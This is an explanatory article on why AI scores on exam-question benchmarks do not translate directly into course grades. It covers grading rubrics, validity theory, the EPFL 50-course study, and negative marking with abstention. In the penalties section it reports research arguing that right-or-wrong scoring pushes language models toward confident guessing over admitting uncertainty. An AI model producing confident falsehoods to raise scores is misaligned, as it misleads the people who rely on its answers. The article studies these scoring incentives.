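# Exam-question benchmarks and course grading rubrics: what AI scores show about performance in a course

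## How a course grade and a benchmark score are made

Researchers often test AI language models with questions written for students. A fixed set of such questions with an answer key is a benchmark, and the usual result is the percentage of questions the model gets right. Some studies take their questions from a university's own exams and assignments and judge whether the model would pass the courses. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) did this for 50 courses at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Universities grade by rules about which work counts, how much it counts and how many marks a wrong answer loses, rather than by counting correct answers over everything a course has ever asked, so the same percentage of correct answers can lead to very different grades.

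In a hypothetical thermodynamics course, the lecturers have kept 100 past questions, 60 from weekly assignments and 40 from final exams, each worth one point. An AI model answers 70 of them correctly. In the course itself, assignments count for 20% of the grade, the exam for 50% and laboratory work for 30%, and students need 50% overall to pass.

A model that answers 70% of the 100 questions correctly could have a course grade anywhere from 32.5% to 90%. At the low end, it answers every assignment question but only 10 of the 40 exam questions correctly, which earns all 20 assignment points and a quarter of the 50 exam points, and it gets no points for the lab. At the high end, it answers all 40 exam questions and half of the assignment questions correctly, which earns 60 points, and it gets all 30 points for the lab. None of the questions tests lab work. If the researchers report how the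 correct answers split between assignments and exams, the range narrows a good deal, but the lab score would still be unknown. A model with exactly 70% on both kinds of question has 49 points without the lab, one short of a pass.

### The grading rubric

A grading rubric is the set of rules that turns all of a student's work in a course into a grade. (Teachers also use "rubric" for the criteria by which they award points to a single essay or report. "Marking guide" is a clearer name for that.) The rubric divides the course into components, the parts that teachers grade separately: here the assignments, the exam and the lab. Each component has a weight, which is its share of the course grade. If a student's score on component k is sₖ, as a fraction of the marks available, and the weight of that component is wₖ, the course score is

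C = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃, where the weights add up to 1.

The pass mark is the value that C has to reach, 0.5 in the thermodynamics course.

Many rubrics add a hurdle, a component that students must pass whatever their other marks. Suppose the thermodynamics course requires at least half of the lab marks. A student with perfect assignments, a perfect exam and no lab work scores 70% overall but fails. Changing the weights could not reproduce this rule, because a weighted sum always lets a strong component make up for a weak one.

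Penalties apply within a component, before it is weighted. Under number-right scoring, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing. Negative marking deducts points for a wrong answer but not for a blank, so abstention, or choosing to leave a question unanswered, becomes sensible. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring rules for multiple-choice benchmarks, gives a standard deduction of 1/(n − 1) of a point on a question with n options, which makes a blind guess worth zero on average. If the thermodynamics exam has four options per question and uses this rule, the model with 10 right and 30 wrong answers loses 30 × 1/3 = 10 points and scores zero on the exam. Its lowest possible course grade falls from 32.5% to 20%. This assumes the model would still have answered all 40 questions. It might have left some blank if given the choice, and answers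 collected under number-right scoring don't show which ones.

### The pooled score

To build a benchmark from a course, researchers collect past questions with their solutions and throw out whatever they cannot mark against a key. They put each remaining question to the model together with a written instruction, compare the answer with the key, and divide the points earned by the points available. The result is a pooled score: the share of points earned over all the questions, whichever component each one came from. With n₁ assignment questions and n₂ exam questions, all worth the same,

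P = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂) / (n₁ + n₂).

The benchmark score is also a weighted average, but its weights are the proportions of each type of question in the lecturers' files. In the thermodynamics course, these are 0.6 for assignments and 0.4 for exams. The course rubric instead gives 0.2 to assignments, 0.5 to exams and 0.3 to a lab, which the benchmark formula omits. Assignments have the largest weight in the benchmark because lecturers set them every week and set an exam once a year, not because any lecturer decided they should count for 60%.

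According to *Check The Scoreboard*, multiple-choice benchmarks for language models tend to use number-right scoring largely because it is simple, while educational testers treat the scoring rule as a design choice that determines which abilities earn marks. For example, giving credit for eliminating wrong options rewards partial knowledge that number-right scoring does not count.

A pooled score of 70% can be an accurate count, but people can make mistakes when they explain what it means.

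### Validity

In educational measurement, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular conclusion drawn from a score. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is "not a property of the test", because the evidence must support the meaning people give to the score and the action they base on it. He applied this to any record of performance, including portfolios, work samples and simulations. On this view, the 100 thermodynamics questions are not valid or invalid in themselves, since they may support one claim about the model but not another.

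Messick also pointed out that a score depends on who is responding as well as on the questions, and that whether its meaning carries over from one group to another has to be tested by experiment. A lecturer who sees 70% on a written exam can make a fair guess at a student's lab work, having watched many students do both. But that experience is with people, so it gives no reason to expect the same link between written answers and lab work in an AI model.

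In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Michael Kane (1990) complained that the literature said more about how to collect evidence than about which evidence a given case needs. He proposed starting from the details of the interpretation. In the later and fuller *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, he proposed writing out the whole argument from the test-taker's responses to the final claim, with the assumption behind each step, and then judging whether the steps are plausible. He described four types of inference, which form a chain in the thermodynamics course.

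1. Scoring leads from answers to a score. It assumes that the answer key is right, that a course marker would award the same points, and that the scoring rule suits the claim.
2. Generalisation leads from these questions to similar ones that the course might have asked. It assumes that the 100 questions are a fair sample and a large enough one.
3. Extrapolation leads from questions of this sort to the wider performance that matters, such as being able to do thermodynamics, lab included.
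4. Decision leads from that performance to an action: a pass, a credit, a change in how the university examines.

Generalisation and extrapolation are easy to confuse, but the rest of the discussion of course grades depends on the difference. Ordinary statistics can handle much of generalisation. If the 100 questions were a random draw, a score of 70% would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 61% to 79%. For the 40 exam questions alone, the same score would give an interval from about 56% to 84%. Adding ten thousand questions would make these intervals very narrow, but the model's lab mark would be just as unknown as before, because written questions do not measure lab work.

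The conflict Messick described between depth and breadth helps explain why written questions dominate benchmarks and courses still have labs. A long performance task examines a skill closely, but it takes so much time that an assessor can set only a few, and a few tasks are a poor basis for general claims. Short questions can cover more ground but examine each skill less closely. A course grade can combine both kinds of evidence, while a benchmark of questions with answer keys has only the second kind.

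Messick calls the weakness in the extrapolation step "construct underrepresentation". The construct is whatever the score is supposed to stand for, and an assessment underrepresents it by leaving out important parts. Whether the 100 questions do this depends on the claim. They may cover "answering written thermodynamics questions" well, but as a measure of "performance in the thermodynamics course" they omit 30% of the grade.

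He also described the opposite fault, in which something irrelevant affects the score. This can make a test too hard for some people, as when a mathematics question requires advanced reading. It can also make a test too easy. A musician who has practiced a piece for years will play it well in a sight-reading exercise, but the examiner will learn nothing about the musician's sight-reading. A language model trained on text that includes a course's old exams and solutions may have the same advantage. Its 70% would then be accurate for those questions but a poor guide to how it would do on next year's.

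Hurdles also limit how far one part of a score can compensate for another. Kane illustrated his method with a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and Messick objected that Kane had not examined the use of a total score. A total lets good work on some algebra skills compensate for poor work on others. Calculus may require a minimum level in each skill, in which case the test should set separate minimum scores. A lecturer who makes the lab a hurdle in thermodynamics has similarly decided that good marks elsewhere can't make up for poor lab work. A pooled score has no such minimums, so any correct answer can make up for any wrong one.

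Theorists disagree about the decision step. Messick included both the meaning of a score and the consequences of using it in validity. Gregory Cizek replied in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that these concerns are incompatible and that combining them under one term has held back theory and practice. His distinction is useful for AI scores even to a reader who prefers Messick's broader concept. Evidence that a model can do a course's assignments is evidence about what a score means. A university that wants to abolish assignments because of that evidence would also have to consider what students learn from doing them, which benchmark scores don't measure.

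### Three conclusions from one score

"The model got 70%" tends to be followed by one of three claims, and writers slide between them without much notice.

The most modest claim is a capability claim, that the model can answer questions of this kind. Supporting it requires the scoring and generalisation steps but very little of the grading rubric, so the weights, hurdles, pass mark and missing lab are irrelevant. The scoring rule does matter, because number-right scoring gives credit for lucky guesses. If all 100 questions have four options, a model that can answer 60 and guesses blindly at the other 40 will get about 10 of those right and score about 70%. A breakdown by topic or type of question would support this claim better than any reweighting towards the course's rubric.

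A grade claim is a claim that the model would earn a certain mark, or a pass, in the course. It depends on the entire rubric: every component, its weight, the penalties, the hurdles and the pass mark. It also depends on the conditions under which the course collects the work, such as time limits. Some grade claims can be supported even when information is missing. The model that answered all 40 exam questions had 60 points without the lab, so in a course with no hurdle and no penalties it would pass, though its grade would be unknown. For the model with 49 points, passing depends on a component for which there is no evidence. A grade claim should therefore come with the lowest and highest course scores that the evidence allows, and it is safe only when both fall on the same side of the pass mark and the model meets any hurdles.

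The remaining claim concerns people. It says that a student could earn the grade by using the model. Borges and colleagues discuss this under the heading of vulnerability, which for a single course comes down to how many marks a student could earn by handing in an AI assistant's work. Here the weights matter again, but only together with a fact that many rubrics leave unstated: which components students complete without supervision. If U is the set of unsupervised components, mₖ the model's score on component k and sₖ the student's own, then a student who hands in the model's work wherever possible gets

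C = (sum of wₖmₖ over components in U) + (sum of wₖsₖ over the rest).

Suppose a thermodynamics student does the assignments at home and sits the exam and the lab under supervision. Without the model, the student would score 40% on the assignments, 40% on the exam and 60% in the lab, for a total of 8 + 20 + 18 = 46 points, and fail. If the student submits the model's answers to the assignments, which score 70%, the total rises to 14 + 20 + 18 = 52 and the student passes, provided that skipping the practice does not lower the exam mark. The student also clears the lab hurdle in person. The model on its own would fail the course because it has no lab work to hand in.

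A model can also earn a high grade in a course that is not vulnerable to AI use. If the only component is a supervised exam, the model might answer 90% of the questions correctly, enough for an excellent grade, but a student with no access to it in the exam room could not submit its answers. Evidence about the grade a model would earn therefore does not establish whether the course is vulnerable, or vice versa. Students can also discard an answer that looks wrong or, under negative marking, leave a doubtful question blank, so a student using the model could score higher on an assignment than the model would alone.

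## The EPFL study of 50 courses

Borges and colleagues wanted to know how far students could get through EPFL by handing in an AI assistant's answers. They collected old questions and had two language models answer them, rather than observing students. They counted a course as passed when the share of correct answers reached a chosen percentage.

### The questions and the prompts

EPFL teachers volunteered exams, assignments and exercise sheets from earlier years. The researchers removed duplicates, questions without a solution and questions that depended on a picture, which cut about 57% of the material. That left 5,579 text questions, of which 3,460 were multiple-choice and 2,119 were open-ended. About 70% were in English and the rest in French. The 50 courses came from bachelor's, master's and online programmes in computer science, mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials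 science.

Some courses contributed far more questions than others. One computer science course supplied 676 multiple-choice questions, almost a fifth of the total, and one physics course supplied 478 open questions. Two online life-science courses supplied one open question each.

The researchers tested GPT-4, which they considered the strongest public model as of November 2023, and GPT-3.5, which students could use for free. They prompted both models with each question in eight ways. The simplest was to give the question and ask for the answer. Another added the most similar question in the collection, with its solution, as an example. In "expert" prompting, the model named three experts in the field, answered as each of them, and took the majority view.

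Three more methods had the model reason before answering. One had it reason step by step, another did the same after showing it four worked examples, and the third had it write a discussion among three imaginary experts who criticise each other's steps. The last two methods had the model check its own work. In one, it looked for mistakes in its earlier step-by-step answer. In the other, it followed a fixed routine of restating the problem, proposing an answer, questioning it and confirming it. Borges and colleagues judged that students were most likely to use the plain, expert and simple step-by-step prompts, based on reports that master's students had written for a class project.

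A program compared the multiple-choice answers with the key, giving partial credit when a question had several right options. For the open questions, GPT-4 itself compared each answer with the official solution and rated it correct (1 point), mostly correct (0.66), mostly incorrect (0.33) or incorrect (0). Teaching staff graded a sample of the answers as a check.

### Two ways to count eight answers

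The eight methods produce eight answers to every question, and the study combines them in two ways. One is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. A student who knows nothing about the subject could do the same with a multiple-choice question by asking it eight times and submitting the most common answer. The vote can be more accurate than any single method because the methods tend to get different questions wrong. In one computer science course, the best method got 88.4% of the multiple-choice questions right and the vote got 91.3%.

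For open questions, the researchers used the most frequent grade rather than the most frequent answer, since no two answers are worded alike. In Borges and colleagues' example, two answers are correct, two mostly correct and four mostly incorrect, so the question is scored as mostly incorrect. A student couldn't use this method to choose an answer, because it requires knowing the grades. The majority score for open questions is therefore better understood as the grade that GPT-4 typically got.

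The looser count takes the best of the eight answers, so the same question scores as correct. The rationale is that a student may recognise a right answer without being able to produce it. That is plausible for some students and some questions, but a student would reach the resulting percentage only by picking the best answer every time.

### Scores and pass rates

GPT-4 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with the plain prompt, 65.1% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 65.8% by majority vote. For 85.1% of the questions, at least one method gave a correct answer. GPT-3.5 answered 52.2% correctly by majority vote.

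Adding seven prompts to a simple request to think step by step, then taking a vote among the answers, raised GPT-4's score on multiple-choice questions from 63.2% to about 68%. On open questions, taking the most frequent grade lowered the score from 66.4% to about 64%. The average gain across both types was less than a percentage point.

Scores varied widely between courses. By majority vote, GPT-4 got 35.6% of the multiple-choice questions right in one mathematics course and 93.6% in an online life-science course. The researchers found it weaker on mathematical derivations and stronger on text and code. Its 82.1% score in the large computer science course also raised its multiple-choice average, which drops from about 68% to 64% without that course. GPT-4 did worse on French multiple-choice questions than on English ones, but the two sets come from mostly different courses, so the gap may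 be due to the subjects.

In the bachelor's courses, GPT-4's accuracy was 38 percentage points lower on questions that instructors rated "very hard" than on those they rated "very easy". The researchers also had students' results for 197 questions, and GPT-4 mostly did well where students did well. The exceptions were typically problems with derivations and long computations, on which students averaged between 50% and 90% while GPT-4's answers were mostly or entirely wrong. A lecturer therefore can't assume that GPT-4 would answer a question correctly just because students find it manageable.

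To turn accuracy into a pass rate, the researchers chose a pass mark and counted the courses in which the majority-vote score reached it. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 reached a pass mark of 50% in 89% of courses, a mark of 60% in 68% of courses and a mark of 70% in 38%. On open questions, it reached the 50% mark in 77% of courses. GPT-3.5 reached the 50% mark in 70% of courses on multiple-choice questions and in half of them on open questions.

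The steep fall between 50% and 70% matters for grading because a modest change to the rules could turn a pass into a fail in courses where GPT-4 scored in that range. Borges and colleagues list its scores by course in an appendix, and it scored at least 50% but less than 70% in 17 of the 35 courses with multiple-choice questions.

It is also easy to misread what the percentages are percentages of. The pass rates for multiple-choice and open questions are separate calculations over different sets of courses. In the appendix, 35 courses have multiple-choice questions, 42 have open questions and 27 have both. "89% of courses" is thus 31 courses out of 35, rather than 44 or 45 out of 50. (The other published pass rates for GPT-4 agree with the appendix to within about two percentage points.)

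Neither calculation scores a course on its real mix of questions. Of the 27 courses with both open and multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 reached 50% on both types in 16 and on neither in two. The other nine count as a pass in one pass rate and a fail in the other. In the course labelled Computer Science #2, for example, GPT-4 scored 66.3% on the 98 open questions but 42.6% on the 54 multiple-choice questions. In Physics #4, it scored 44.1% on 24 open questions and 69.4% on 36 multiple-choice questions.

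Whether GPT-4 would reach 50% in Computer Science #2 comes down to how many marks the lecturer gives to each type. If open questions carry a share w of the marks, the score is

66.3w + 42.6(1 − w),

which reaches 50 when w is about 0.31. With fewer marks than that on open questions, GPT-4 fails. The appendix gives the number of questions of each type but not the marks they carried in the course.

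Some of the passes and fails also depend on only a few answers, because ten of the 42 courses with open questions have fewer than five. One online life-science course counts as passed because GPT-4 answered its only open question correctly, and another counts as failed because its answer to the only one was mostly incorrect. Leaving out all ten courses raises GPT-4's pass rate on open questions from 76% to 81%.

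### What the pass rates leave out

Borges and colleagues name three differences between their pass rates and real grades. Some EPFL courses deduct marks for a wrong multiple-choice answer, while the study gives it zero. The questions from a course may not match the weights in its rubric. For example, half of them might come from assignments even though the exam makes up 90% of the grade. Many EPFL courses also include a lab or a project, which the study leaves out because there is no correct answer to mark it against. The researchers argue that the study is still a useful test of vulnerability, since other universities grade differently.

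They don't estimate how much any of the three would raise or lower the pass rates. They also don't report accuracy separately for exam and assignment questions, so readers can't tell how well GPT-4 did on the assignments, which students often do unsupervised.

### How the study was publicised

In the abstract, Borges and colleagues carefully limit their claim to "nonproject assessments", which they write that the models already pass in large numbers of core courses. Their wording seems to have become more careful over time. In the results section of the preprint, they wrote that a user with no knowledge of the subject could answer enough questions to pass a majority of the courses. In the journal version, they wrote that such a user could pass the nonproject assessments in a majority of the courses.

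The phrase covers one of the three differences by making clear that projects are missing. But "pass" still suggests that somebody applied the courses' penalties and weights to the remaining work, and nobody did. The journal's short summary for general readers is less precise, referring to "examination questions" although the collection includes assignments and exercises. The title, *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, refers to a whole degree.

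EPFL's own news item, published three days after the paper, reused the paper's title and opened with the looser count, according to which systems like GPT-4 could answer "up to 85%" of assessment questions correctly. It gave the 65.8% figure further down and did not mention penalties, the balance of assignments and exams, or the missing labs and projects.

It also quoted Anna Sotnikova, a co-author, as saying that the 65% came from "the most basic, no knowledge prompt strategy". She is right that the vote requires no knowledge of the subject, and the simple step-by-step prompt did almost as well on average, but the most basic prompt, which is just the question pasted in, scored 55.9%. The difference is larger when counted by course. On multiple-choice questions, the basic prompt reached 50% in 15 of the 35 courses, the step-by-step prompt in 26 and the vote in 31.

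The paper's title asked whether ChatGPT could get an engineering degree, but the headline of LeadDev's article on the study, *ChatGPT can get an engineering degree. What do we do now?* (2024), stated it as fact. The article gave the figure as around 66% of exam questions.

### Accuracy since then

The scores were out of date by the time the study was published. According to EPFL's news item, the researchers had finished the work about a year earlier and expected a rerun to give higher numbers. No one seems to have published a reply to the study. Its questions, model answers and code are public, so anyone could repeat it with a newer model. Until someone does, evidence about current accuracy has to come from other questions.

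The result closest to a real course is from an engineering thermodynamics exam at RPTU Kaiserslautern, a German university. In spring 2025, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues gave OpenAI's model o3 the exam, including its diagrams, a few days after 90 students had taken it (*Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics*, 2025). They marked its answers the same way as the students', giving most of the points for analysing the problem and setting up the equations rather than for the final number. In three separate runs, o3 scored above 90% and beat every student. Only one student had earned an A, and 58% had failed.

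This is much better evidence about a grade than a pooled score, at least for one exam. The questions were new, so o3 could not have learned the solutions from old exam papers, and course staff graded the answers using the course's own marking scheme. According to the abstract, o3 solved all the problems correctly, but the results include a major mistake on the properties of a constant-density fluid. The improvement from a few months earlier is still striking. In late 2024, Loubet and colleagues tested older models on advanced textbook-style problems that were easier than the exam and contained no graphics. GPT-4 earned 47.5% of the points and GPT-4o earned 55.2%.

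*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares old and new models on the same 615 questions, although these are not a set of course exams. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, scored 63.9%, close to GPT-4's result at EPFL. GPT-5 scored 84.9% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0%. Under the paper's stricter "Complete Answer" scoring, GPT-4 Turbo fell to 13.2% and Claude Fable 5 to 50.9%. The newer models are far ahead under either rule, but whether the best of them seem very good or mediocre depends on the scoring.

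On questions that consist mostly of text, other recent scores range from about 80% to almost 100%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models scored 80–87% in subjects such as databases and algorithm design. In electronics, where every question came with a figure, two of the four scored below 60%. Several newer models scored 97–99% on *EngTrace* (2025), a collection of automatically generated engineering problems. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 model, answered 171 of 172 questions correctly on exams for specialist training in rheumatology. Several other models were also marked wrong on the remaining question, so the answer key may be at fault.

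None of these three is a university course exam. Evidence about coursework is less precise but supports the same conclusion. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tested models on the assignments of two courses, one in Python and one in game theory. The models got nearly everything right in Python at every level of difficulty, and the newer models were catching up on the harder game theory questions.

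Other papers report lower scores. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models scored from 54.8% (Gemini 2.0, an older model) to 78.1% (Grok 4.3) over three multiple-choice statistics exams. Even the highest score is well below what the rheumatology result might suggest. Readers should check which models a recent paper tested before taking its scores as current. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 57–64% on multiple-choice questions from real university exams, similar to the EPFL result, but it tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024.

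In August 2026, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that AI can "produce credible solutions and provide reasonable responses to almost any written assignment" in its undergraduate curriculum, as quoted by Higher Ed Dive. This is the committee's judgement, not a score, and it covers only written work. The Next Web's headline, *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*, again went further than the finding by leaving out "credible" and "written".

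Higher accuracy makes some of the grading differences less important. Suppose the model in the hypothetical thermodynamics course answered 95 of the 100 questions correctly instead of 70. If all five mistakes were in the exam, it would get 20 points from the assignments and 43.75 from the exam. If all five were in the assignments, it would get 18.3 and 50. Its total without the lab would be between 63.75 and 68.3 points, compared with 32.5 to 60 for the model with 70 correct answers. It would no longer fail because of which questions it got wrong, but it could still fail if students had to pass the lab separately.

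## Penalties for wrong answers

Borges and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same score for a wrong multiple-choice answer as for a blank. Some EPFL courses score a wrong answer lower than a blank, so a model needs higher accuracy to pass them. The required accuracy is simple to calculate if the model answers every question, but if it can leave some blank, the result also depends on which ones it skips.

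### What a deduction does to a score

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and a blank earns nothing. A model that answers every question and gets a share p of them right has an average score of

S = p − L(1 − p).

If each wrong answer loses L = 1/3 of a point, a model that gets 70% of the questions right and the rest wrong scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Weaker models lose more because they make more mistakes. With the same penalty, a model with 50% accuracy loses 16.7 percentage points and a model with 95% accuracy loses 1.7.

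The effect on a course grade also depends on the component's weight. If the exam in the hypothetical thermodynamics course, worth 50% of the grade, uses this deduction, the model with 70% on both assignments and exam earns 30 points from the exam instead of 35. Its total without the lab drops from 49 to 44, so passing requires six points from the lab instead of one.

The same reasoning shows when to answer a single question. If the chance of being right is q, answering earns q − L(1 − q) on average and a blank earns zero. Answering is therefore better when

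q > L/(1 + L).

This break-even chance is 25% for L = 1/3, 33.3% for L = 1/2 and 50% for L = 1. Under number-right scoring, L and the break-even chance are both zero, so even a random guess has a higher expected score than a blank answer.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use test scoring to explain why language models keep producing confident falsehoods. When a test marks answers only as right or wrong, a model that always guesses scores higher than a similar model that expresses uncertainty. Most tests of language models work this way, they argue, so developers who optimise for test scores end up encouraging confident guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, which contains hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which contains programming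 tasks.

The standard deduction of 1/(n − 1) on a question with n options removes the reward for blind guessing. Putting it into the formula gives a break-even chance of

[1/(n − 1)] / [n/(n − 1)] = 1/n,

which is exactly the chance that a blind guess is right. With four options, a guess gains one point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point the rest of the time, for an average of zero. For the model that knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses at the rest, the deduction cancels the ten or so points gained by luck and brings the score back from about 70 to 60.

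### The accuracy needed to pass

To find the accuracy that a model needs for a pass mark m, set S equal to m and solve for p:

p = (m + L)/(1 + L).

For a pass mark of 50%, the model needs to get 62.5% of the questions right if L = 1/3, 66.7% if L = 1/2 and 75% if L = 1.

These figures can be compared with the EPFL curve, where GPT-4's multiple-choice pass rate is 89% at a pass mark of 50%, 68% at 60% and 38% at 70%. The table makes this comparison for the standard deduction with different numbers of options.

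| Options per question | Deduction L | Accuracy needed for a score of 50% | GPT-4's pass rate at EPFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, no deduction | 0 | 50% | 89% |
| 5 | 1/4 | 60% | 68% |
| 4 | 1/3 | 62.5% | between 38% and 68% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 66.7% | between 38% and 68% |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 38% or less |

If each question has four options, the penalty would lower GPT-4's average score by only about 11 points, from 68% to 57%, but GPT-4 would pass between about 13 and 24 of the 35 courses with multiple-choice questions, instead of 31. Linear interpolation between the two nearest points on the curve would put the pass rate at about 60%. The number of passes would fall this much because GPT-4's scores in so many courses are just above the old pass mark.

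The calculation gives a penalty of that size its largest possible effect. It assumes that all 35 courses deduct marks, but Borges and colleagues mention deductions only in "certain courses". If only half did, and those were otherwise typical, the drop would be about half as large. It also assumes that every question has four options and one right answer, and that GPT-4 always chose an option. The study's instructions for reading GPT-4's answers allowed for responses that named no option, which a course would treat as blanks rather than mistakes.

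These deductions lower newer models' scores much less. A model with 90% accuracy would score 86.7% at L = 1/3 and 80% at L = 1.

### Would the pass mark stay the same?

A lecturer who deducts marks may also lower the pass mark to allow for lower scores. If the lecturer lowers it from 50% to 33.3%, a model that gets half of the four-option questions right still passes, because it scores 0.5 − 0.5/3 = 0.333. GPT-4's pass rate would then return to 89%, the same as without the deduction. A pass mark of 40% would require 55% accuracy and give a pass rate between 68% and 89%.

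Whether a lecturer should make this change depends on what the pass mark is meant to do. A student who knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest averages 50% under number-right scoring and 33.3% under the standard deduction. A lecturer who wants the same students to pass should therefore lower the pass mark, but one who introduced the deduction because too many students were passing by luck would want to leave it at 50%, so that students have to know half of the answers.

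The effect of a deduction also depends on whether students guess when they are unsure. A student who knows half of the answers and leaves the rest blank scores 50% with or without the deduction. If the whole class did this, the deduction would barely lower anyone's marks, and the lecturer would have little reason to change the pass mark. The deduction would then make it harder for a model that guesses to pass, but not for the students.

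The 38–68% range is the effect of a deduction with everything else held fixed. Predicting what would happen in an actual EPFL course would require both its penalty and its pass mark.

### Questions with several right answers

The formula above does not fit multiple-choice questions with more than one right option. For these, Borges and colleagues gave credit in proportion to the number of right options the model chose, with no penalty for wrong ones. As described, this rule would let a student with no knowledge of the subject and no AI model get full marks on these questions by ticking every box.

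GPT-4 had no particular reason to do this, because the prompt asked for all the correct answers and did not mention the scoring rule. The rule could still raise its score, since GPT-4 lost no credit for including a wrong option alongside the right ones.

Real exams can treat the same mistake very differently. The JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, gives four marks for ticking all the right options and no wrong ones. An incomplete answer with no wrong options earns one mark for each right option ticked, and an answer with any wrong option loses two marks. A milder rule would subtract the share of wrong options ticked from the share of right options ticked. The table compares the three rules for a question on which A and B are right and C and D are wrong, with full marks counted as 1.

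| Options ticked | EPFL study | JEE Advanced | Right share minus wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

A model that tends to tick one option too many could get a perfect score under the EPFL study's rule and a negative score on the Indian exam. Adding a penalty for wrong ticks can only lower the score of an existing answer, so the EPFL rule can only overstate how GPT-4's answers would score with such a penalty. The size of the overstatement depends on how many of the questions had several right answers and how often GPT-4 ticked too many options. Anyone with the published questions and answers could count both.

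### Rescoring old answers or telling the model the rule

The calculations so far apply a deduction to answers the model gave without knowing about it. A researcher could instead tell the model about the deduction, let it leave questions blank and collect new answers. The two methods may give different scores, and either could give the higher one.

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-option questions, with a 95% chance of getting each of 60 questions right and a 40% chance on each of the other 40. If it answers everything, it can expect 57 + 16 = 73 right answers and 27 wrong ones. At L = 1, where each wrong answer loses one point, it scores 46, below a pass mark of 50%. If it leaves the 40 hard questions blank, it can expect 57 right and 3 wrong, which earns 54 points and a pass. Rescoring answers from a test without penalties can therefore fail a model that could pass by skipping the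 hard questions.

At L = 1/3, leaving out the hard questions is a mistake because it earns 57 − 1 = 56 points, while answering everything earns 73 − 9 = 64. A 40% chance of answering correctly is below the break-even point for the large penalty but well above it for the small one.

With the standard deduction, a model that correctly estimates each option's chance of being right cannot raise its expected score by leaving a single-answer question blank. The chances of the n options add up to 100%, so the most likely one has at least a 1/n chance, which is the break-even point. Rescoring old answers therefore gives the best result such a model can expect. Leaving a question blank can help only if the penalty is larger than the standard one, or if the option the model picks is right less often than a blind guess, as can happen with trick questions.

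### GPT-4 and the marking scheme of an entrance exam

In one experiment, telling GPT-4 about the penalties made its score much worse. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (Arora, Singh and Mausam, 2023) introduced JEEBench, a benchmark of 515 questions from the JEE Advanced exams held between 2016 and 2023. The 110 questions with one right option give three marks for a correct answer and deduct one for a wrong answer. The 186 questions with several right options follow the harsher rule described above. These two groups together are worth 1,074 marks.

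GPT-4 first answered these questions step by step, with no information about the marking scheme. It earned 489 marks and lost 181 for wrong answers, for a total of 308. Arora and colleagues then added the exact scheme to each question and allowed GPT-4 to skip questions. This time it earned 404 marks and lost 206, for a total of 198.

GPT-4 could have lost the 85 positive marks by skipping questions it would have got right. But skipping can't explain why the penalties rose by 25 marks, because a skipped question carries no penalty. The extra instructions must also have changed some answers for the worse. This is a reason to be careful with any comparison in which researchers change the prompt as well as the scoring rule.

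Arora and colleagues then used a rule to decide when to answer, instead of leaving the decision to GPT-4. They had GPT-4 answer each question eight times and measured confidence in an option by the share of responses that chose it. They found the confidence thresholds that would have earned the most marks on the 2016 to 2021 exams, then tested them on the 2022 and 2023 exams. On the later exams, a single step-by-step answer to each question earned 66 marks, combining the eight answers without tuned thresholds earned 69, and using the thresholds earned 72. The three extra marks are no more than one single-answer question is worth, so the result is weak evidence that thresholds help.

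For single-answer questions, the best threshold was 0.125, or one response in eight. Any option with a single vote reaches that, so the rule amounts to always giving the most popular answer. This matches the break-even formula, because the standard deduction for four options is a loss of one mark against a gain of three, and the most popular of four options always has at least a quarter of the votes. GPT-4 was also slightly underconfident when few of its responses agreed, so the answers it gave in those cases were right more often than their share of the votes would imply.

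For questions with several right options, the best threshold was 0.75, because one wrong tick can cancel the credit for the right ones. Suppose three of the four options are right, and only A is certain to be among them. Ticking A alone earns one mark. Ticking both A and B earns two marks if B is right but loses two if B is wrong. If B is right with probability q, ticking it raises the expected score only if 2q − 2(1 − q) > 1, or q > 0.75. The exact figure varies with the question, but the example shows why a bare majority of votes was not enough.

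The exam also shows that a raw mark means little without the standard used to judge it. Arora and colleagues estimated that GPT-4, with the thresholds, would have earned about 77 of the 360 marks in the 2023 exam. That is 21%, which would be a clear fail in a course with a pass mark of 50%, but it would have placed GPT-4 in the top fifth of candidates because the exam is very hard and the institutes select by rank.

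### Negative marking with newer models

*Check The Scoreboard* has much broader evidence on how models respond when told about a deduction for wrong answers. It tested 31 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. One prompt described number-right scoring, and another described the standard deduction and allowed the model to abstain.

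The rankings hardly changed. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the rank correlation between the two rules was 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. Rewording the number-right prompt changed the order about as much, with a correlation of 0.93. This is expected, because if every model answered every question, the deduction would lower all their scores without changing the order, since p − L(1 − p) always rises with p. Schemes that asked for a different kind of answer changed the order more. For example, the correlation fell to 0.80 when models had to name the options they thought were wrong.

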